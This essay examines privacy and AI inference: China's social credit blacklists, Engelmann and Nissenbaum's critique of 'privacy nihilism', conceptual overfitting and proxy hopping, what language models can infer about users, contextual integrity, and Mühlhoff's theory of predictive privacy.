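Bowker and Star observed that people tend to forget someone chose the categories. Engelmann cites their further argument that secrecy helps categories look natural. This is a reason to publish the categories' definitions, whether or not seeing their own profiles influences people.

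In China, the state classifies people and companies across the whole society through its social credit system, which publishes blacklists of those that have broken rules and redlists of those it praises. In *Blacklists and Redlists in the Chinese Social Credit System*, Engelmann, Chen and colleagues (2021) examined the official platforms of 30 provincial-level divisions in 2019 and counted 273 blacklists and 154 redlists. They found no social credit scores on these platforms, contrary to a common Western picture of the system, although some local programmes do score residents, including one in northern China examined in *Moral Digital Governance on the Ground*. All 30 divisions had a blacklist of people and companies that had failed to fulfil a court order, known as "Lao Lai". People on it can face bans from flights and high-speed trains. Nobody should have a veto over such a listing, which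 can be accurate, but only eight platforms offered a standard way to contest a record. Some redlists also involved judgements of character, such as one called "Tianjin Good Man".

According to *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a report by the German research institute MERICS, thousands of documents regulate the system but none clearly defines "credit". Stories on the national platform give the public a more concrete idea of what the state means by honesty. In a study that forms part of Engelmann's dissertation, Mo Chen, Engelmann and Grossklags analysed 100 stories that praised people and 100 that blamed them. The people praised had returned lost property, helped others or repaid debts despite having little money. The people blamed had all deliberately failed to repay a debt. Yet 59 of the 100 blaming stories gave no justification for calling the person a "Lao Lai". The stories also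 generally did not explain how the person had got into debt, so readers could not tell whether illness or the loss of a job had played a part. This kind of messaging may still work. The University of Vienna's *Protecting society from itself* (2026) describes research by H. Christoph Steinhardt and Christian Göbel, who found that the state had some success in presenting its deeper reach as protection against a society that allegedly lacks norms.

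## Proxies, and the claim that AI can infer anything

The EU, the United States, Canada and China all protect sensitive data more strictly than other data. Such rules work only if companies can't easily get around them. If a company could work out people's illnesses from their electricity bills, a law covering only medical records would protect very little.

Some privacy scholars fear that AI has made this possible for every category. Engelmann and Nissenbaum answer them in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*. The position they oppose has two premises:

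1. AI can infer everything about a person from anything else about that person.
2. If it can, laws that single out some categories of data are pointless.

Anyone who accepts both premises should give up the categories, a position the authors call *privacy nihilism*. They dispute the first premise, arguing that many of the most striking demonstrations of AI's powers come from badly designed models. Nobody has therefore shown that AI can infer everything, they argue, and the conclusion doesn't follow.

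They add that similar worries have come up before. When governments computerised tax, health and school records in the 1970s and 80s, critics warned of a "dossier society". In the 2000s, critics feared that states would assemble harmless details into revealing "mosaics", but lawmakers kept the categories both times.

### Who holds this view?

Daniel Solove, an American scholar of privacy law, writes in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024) that "most" nonsensitive data give rise to inferences about sensitive data, and that nearly all personal data can arguably be sensitive as a result. This is slightly weaker than the first premise, but Solove accepts the conclusion. He calls the sensitive data approach a dead end and wants the law to look at harm and risk instead.

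But Solove has other reasons for this. He thinks that the categories are arbitrary, that no coherent theory determines what belongs on the list, and that many of the boundaries are too blurry to use. These claims could all be true even if AI inferred nothing, so refuting the first premise doesn't refute Solove.

Engelmann and Nissenbaum also quote the legal scholars Paul Ohm and Scott Peppet, who asked in a 2016 chapter what would happen if every fact about a person revealed every other fact. Wilson (2017), reviewing *Big data is not a monolith*, the book that contains the chapter, reports that Ohm and Peppet thought this was not yet true but increasingly likely. Peppet was similarly cautious in an earlier article, *Regulating the Internet of Things* (2014), where he wrote in a heading that combining sensor data "may mean" that everything reveals everything.

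Peppet was bolder about particular kinds of data, claiming that a home's electricity use can reveal when people shower, how affluent they are and even how depressed they may be. The evidence is uneven. Researchers had identified films from a television's electrical interference 96% of the time, by matching fifteen-minute recordings against a database of 1,200 minutes of film. Peppet offers no such result for depression, only examples of what a meter might show, such as a resident who sleeps restlessly.

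So none of these scholars quite asserts the first premise, and Engelmann and Nissenbaum themselves say it risks being a caricature. But a nihilist could rely on a much weaker premise. If companies can infer enough sensitive facts from enough ordinary data, rules about the data they collect will often fail.

The second premise is easier to attack, although the paper spends less time on it. A law can restrict the data that go into a system or the conclusions that come out. Even if AI could infer religion from anything, a law could forbid employers to infer it, and that law would need the category "religion". EU law already contains a few bans of this kind. Solove worries that categories defined by possible inferences will cover everything, because nearly any data *could* reveal something sensitive. A rule that applied only when somebody drew the inference would avoid most of that problem, but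 it would be harder to enforce because companies can draw inferences in secret.

### Conceptual overfitting

*Conceptual overfitting* means forcing a complex construct onto convenient data that represent it poorly or not at all. It differs from ordinary overfitting in machine learning, where a model learns chance patterns in its training data and then fails on new data. A model with conceptual overfitting can still score well on new data. Engelmann and Nissenbaum find conceptual overfitting at three stages of development.

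It can begin when developers collect data. To infer political orientation, they might gather whatever social media profiles offer, such as likes and the number of friends. They train a model on users who have stated their party, then apply it to users who haven't. Nobody has to say beforehand what political orientation is, or why the number of someone's friends should reveal it. The authors compare this to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. Engelmann and three colleagues had earlier found the same attitude in teaching. Most of the introductory AI courses they analysed on YouTube stressed large datasets and neglected data quality.

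Another weakness of this method is that developers can test the model only on people who state their party. These people may behave differently online from those who keep quiet about politics, so the accuracy score may not apply to the people whose party the model is needed to infer.

Developers next produce the ground truth. Suppose five annotators classify the person in a photograph using a fixed list of races. Three choose "Hispanic" and two choose "White". Developers usually settle such disagreements by majority vote, so the dataset records "Hispanic" as the one correct answer and omits the disagreement from the model's training data. A high score would show only that the model agrees with the majority of annotators, who may be wrong about how the people in the photographs would describe themselves.

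Depression is a harder case. In the study that found signs of depression in Instagram photos, researchers paid crowdworkers to complete a clinically validated questionnaire, sorted them into "depressed" and "healthy" by their answers, and trained a model to separate the groups by the colours of their photos. Engelmann and Nissenbaum object that doctors treat such a questionnaire as one piece of evidence, alongside interviews, examinations and medical history. That is a good reason not to call the model's output a diagnosis. But in the sentence Engelmann and Nissenbaum quote, the researchers claim only "new avenues for early screening and detection", and a screening sign doesn't have to capture everything about an illness. A screening tool would, however, have to predict what doctors find, and labels from a questionnaire can only show whether colours predict questionnaire scores.

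AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins and earned its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, shows what better ground truth can do. Its developers trained it on the Protein Data Bank, to which more than 50,000 structural biologists have contributed since 1971, and drew on about a century of research into what a protein structure is. The contrast is fair, but the developers' care explains only part of it. A protein has a structure whatever anyone thinks of it, while fifty years of careful labelling might not produce a label that everyone accepts for a contested concept such as political orientation.

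The last stage is evaluation. One model predicts from people's faces whether they are Democrats or Republicans, with a reported accuracy of 72%. Engelmann and Nissenbaum admit that they can't say how high a score must be to show that a model works, and think nobody else can either. They also criticise the cut-off that turns a probability into a label. If a model gives someone an 80% probability of being a Republican, it labels that person a Republican if the cut-off is 79% but not if it is 81%.

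The paper conflates the 72%, which describes the model's record over many people, with the 80%, which is an estimate about one person. And a cut-off need not be arbitrary. Suppose that wrongly applying a label to somebody does four times as much harm as missing somebody it fits. At probability *p*, applying the label has an expected harm of 4 × (1 − *p*), and withholding it has an expected harm of *p*. The two are equal when *p* is 0.8, so 80% is the right cut-off. This calculation requires a trustworthy probability and a label with a clear meaning, and a conceptually overfitted model provides neither. Someone also has to decide whose harm counts, and a company left to itself will probably count its own.

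The criticism is weaker where a company wants to predict an outcome it can later observe, as lenders can with missed payments. Many American insurers use credit scores to set premiums, assuming that people who are careful with money also drive carefully. A device that records speed and hard braking, such as the Progressive device Peppet describes, measures driving much more directly. But if credit scores predict the cost of claims, the insurer doesn't need to know why. Conceptual overfitting would be a problem only if the insurer also called people with low scores "reckless".

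### Proxy hopping

Sometimes the data are so far from the construct that developers first infer something in between, which Engelmann and Nissenbaum call *proxy hopping*. In their example, Olsen and Torresen (2016) recorded signals from a phone's accelerometer, a sensor that detects movement, while participants walked or moved in other ways. A model could infer from these signals that someone was walking. The participants also answered a questionnaire about their emotions, so that their movement could serve as a proxy for how they felt. Each step needs its own ground truth, and Engelmann and Nissenbaum warn that errors may compound.

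An invented example shows how much a second step can lower accuracy. Suppose a phone first decides whether a person is walking briskly, yes or no, and then uses that answer to decide whether the person is in a good mood, yes or no. Each step is right 80% of the time, the errors are independent, and a wrong "yes" is as likely as a wrong "no". The final answer is right if both steps are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or if both are wrong and the errors cancel out (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), which gives an accuracy of 68%. A third such step would lower it to about 61%, and more steps would bring it closer to 50%, the same as a coin toss.

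Real errors rarely follow such a simple pattern, and developers can measure the total error by checking the final answers against what people say they feel. So proxy hopping doesn't always hide a model's errors, but it gives developers more chances to choose a convenient label, and checking the final answers can't correct a poor questionnaire.

### What current models can infer

The paper's examples are mostly older models, each built for one task. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can draw many different inferences from ordinary text and pictures without being trained for each one. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) reviews work in which these models inferred people's location, occupation or ethnicity from everyday conversation. *Beyond PII* (2025) adds age, income and sex, and notes that language models have made such inferences more accurate and made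 them possible at scale.

In April 2025, ChatGPT users began uploading photos of dimly lit bars and random street corners, and OpenAI's then-new o3 and o4-mini models often named the place correctly. The objection of conceptual overfitting doesn't apply here, because a photo of a street is relevant evidence of where someone stood, and where they stood is a matter of fact. These models are now well over a year old, so current ones can probably do at least as well.

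*When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) tested whether a model could profile users from the adverts they had been shown, without anything they had written or posted. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right level of education 51% of the time and the right employment status 53% of the time, compared with 34% and 38% for human judges. Both the model and the judges did poorly on income. This looks like proxy hopping that partly works, because platforms often choose adverts by what they have already inferred about a user.

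The same study supports Engelmann and Nissenbaum's complaint about accuracy scores. In a separate test, which judged each user as a whole, a program that always guessed "employed full-time" would have been right 56.71% of the time, because so many of the users were. Since it would never have identified anyone in another category, it scored only 24.13% on a measure that takes every category into account. Gemini beat guesses based on the Australian census for nearly every attribute, so its results reflect more than the makeup of the population, but we could learn very little from 53% on its own.

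*Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) notes that many tests use clean data that researchers designed to contain sensitive information, whereas most of what people do online is noisy and may have nothing to do with the attribute being inferred. The tests also usually look for a fixed list of attributes, which assumes the snoop already knows what to look for. So the published results may overstate what a model would learn from a typical user's data.

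Conceptual overfitting still matters for constructs such as personality, where researchers usually have to score a model against a questionnaire, and ethnicity, which people define in different ways. It matters little for where someone lives or what job they do. Engelmann and Nissenbaum concede that AI's power to infer poses "unprecedented challenges" to privacy regulation, above all to laws based only on the type of data. Their criticism therefore rules out the more extravagant claims about AI but leaves the practical problem, which they want to solve with Nissenbaum's theory.

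### Contextual integrity

On this theory, privacy is the appropriate flow of information. Social life consists of contexts such as healthcare, education and commerce, and each has its own norms about who may tell what to whom. A full description of a flow specifies five parameters: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the data type and the *transmission principle*, which is the condition under which the information moves, such as "with consent" or "in confidence".

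Rainer Mühlhoff's *Predictive privacy* (2021) describes how some American retailers tried to identify pregnant customers from their shopping, a practice that came to light in 2012. The retailers found customers who had bought baby products, looked back through their earlier purchases, and trained models to recognise the early signs of pregnancy. The table compares such an inference with a woman telling her doctor that she is pregnant.

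| Parameter | Telling a doctor | The shop's inference |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The woman | The woman |
| Sender | The woman | The shop's analysts |
| Recipient | Her doctor | The shop's marketing department |
| Data type | Pregnancy | Pregnancy |
| Transmission principle | In confidence | Without her knowledge |

A law based only on data type would treat the two alike. Engelmann and Nissenbaum want regulators to use all five parameters, as the American health privacy law HIPAA already does when it specifies who may receive health information and what they may do with it. They make the same point against companies such as Clearview AI, which defend their data collection by saying the data are "publicly available", a description that leaves out who is collecting the data and on what terms.

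A norm also has to be *legitimate*, which in this theory means that it supports the purposes and values of its context. Medical confidentiality clearly does, because patients who trust their doctors speak more openly and get better care. The shop's case is harder to judge. Its managers could say that the purpose of commerce is to get people the goods they want, and that coupons for nappies do that. The woman could answer that she hadn't told her family yet and that the coupons came in the post. We can't use the standard to settle this until people agree on what shopping is for. The authors mostly use examples from medicine, law and education, where the purposes are clearer.

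The shop's inference also may not count as a flow. The woman gave the shop her purchase data in the ordinary way, and the shop has not passed anything on. One could hold that anyone who obtained information legitimately may infer whatever they like from it. The table avoids this problem by treating analysts and marketers as separate parties, but in a small shop they may be the same person. With a chatbot, it's even harder to identify a sender and a recipient, because one program can infer something from a user's messages and use it in its next reply.

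The best answer the authors could give is probably to put the limit on the original flow. The woman would hand over her purchase data on the condition that the shop uses them only for, say, refunds and stock control. HIPAA and researchers' promises to their participants include limits on use. This would work, but it is a rule about what a recipient does with information, and calling it a rule about flow adds little. The authors don't work out the regulatory detail, so it isn't clear which inferences a shop or a chatbot company could still make.

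Other researchers treat the question as open. Gerdon and Longin (2025), in *When Does Inference-making Violate Individuals' Privacy (Rights)?*, ask when an inference infringes someone's privacy and discuss how to study this by asking the public. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) examines inferences by chatbots, because earlier work had shown that models could infer personal facts from conversations but had not shown how users judge such inferences.

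### Predictive privacy

Showing that a score is meaningless doesn't protect the people who are scored. If an employer uses software marketed as measuring "emotional stability" from the way applicants walk, those with low scores can lose the job whether or not the software measures anything. Engelmann and Nissenbaum recognise that conceptually overfitted models can cause discrimination and other harm. But their main argument is about what AI can't do, and a reader could take it to mean that there is less to regulate.

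Mühlhoff's account starts from the harm. A system violates someone's *predictive privacy* if it meets three conditions:

- it predicts sensitive information about them against their will or without their knowledge;
- it does so on the basis of data about many other people;
- the prediction leads to decisions that affect anyone's well-being or freedom.

Mühlhoff judges whether a prediction is sensitive by what it does to the person, not by a fixed list. The prediction doesn't have to be accurate to count. A credit score counts if it keeps someone from getting a loan, even if they would recognise nothing of themselves in it.

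Mühlhoff also argues that a company crosses what he calls the *prediction gap* when it treats what might be true of a person as what is true. Suppose that 80 out of 100 customers with a certain pattern of purchases are pregnant. A shop that treats all 100 as pregnant is applying knowledge about the group to each person, and it will be wrong about 20 of them. Customers cannot prevent this by keeping quiet about a pregnancy, because the shop learned the pattern from other customers. Mühlhoff concludes that data protection has to be collective, and he thinks there may be good reasons to give up predictive analytics altogether.

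His definition doesn't make clear whether every effect on well-being counts or only adverse ones. It covers decisions that "affect" well-being, but he explains it in terms of adverse decisions. Facebook has said that it uses AI to detect suicidal users from their posts and alerts the authorities in acute cases. If every effect counts, this violates predictive privacy whenever the user didn't know about it, even if it saves the user's life. If only adverse effects count, someone has to decide whether a visit from the police is adverse. With contextual integrity, we can at least argue about this by asking what purposes the alert serves.

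The two accounts also miss different cases. An applicant who badly needs a job may knowingly agree to the emotional stability test. The test may not violate her predictive privacy, since it isn't against her will in any obvious sense, but she can still object that it measures nothing. If a stranger uses a chatbot to work out where a woman took a photograph but does nothing with the answer, Mühlhoff deliberately leaves open whether this harms her privacy. Under contextual integrity, it can count as a harm because someone has learned her whereabouts who should not know them.
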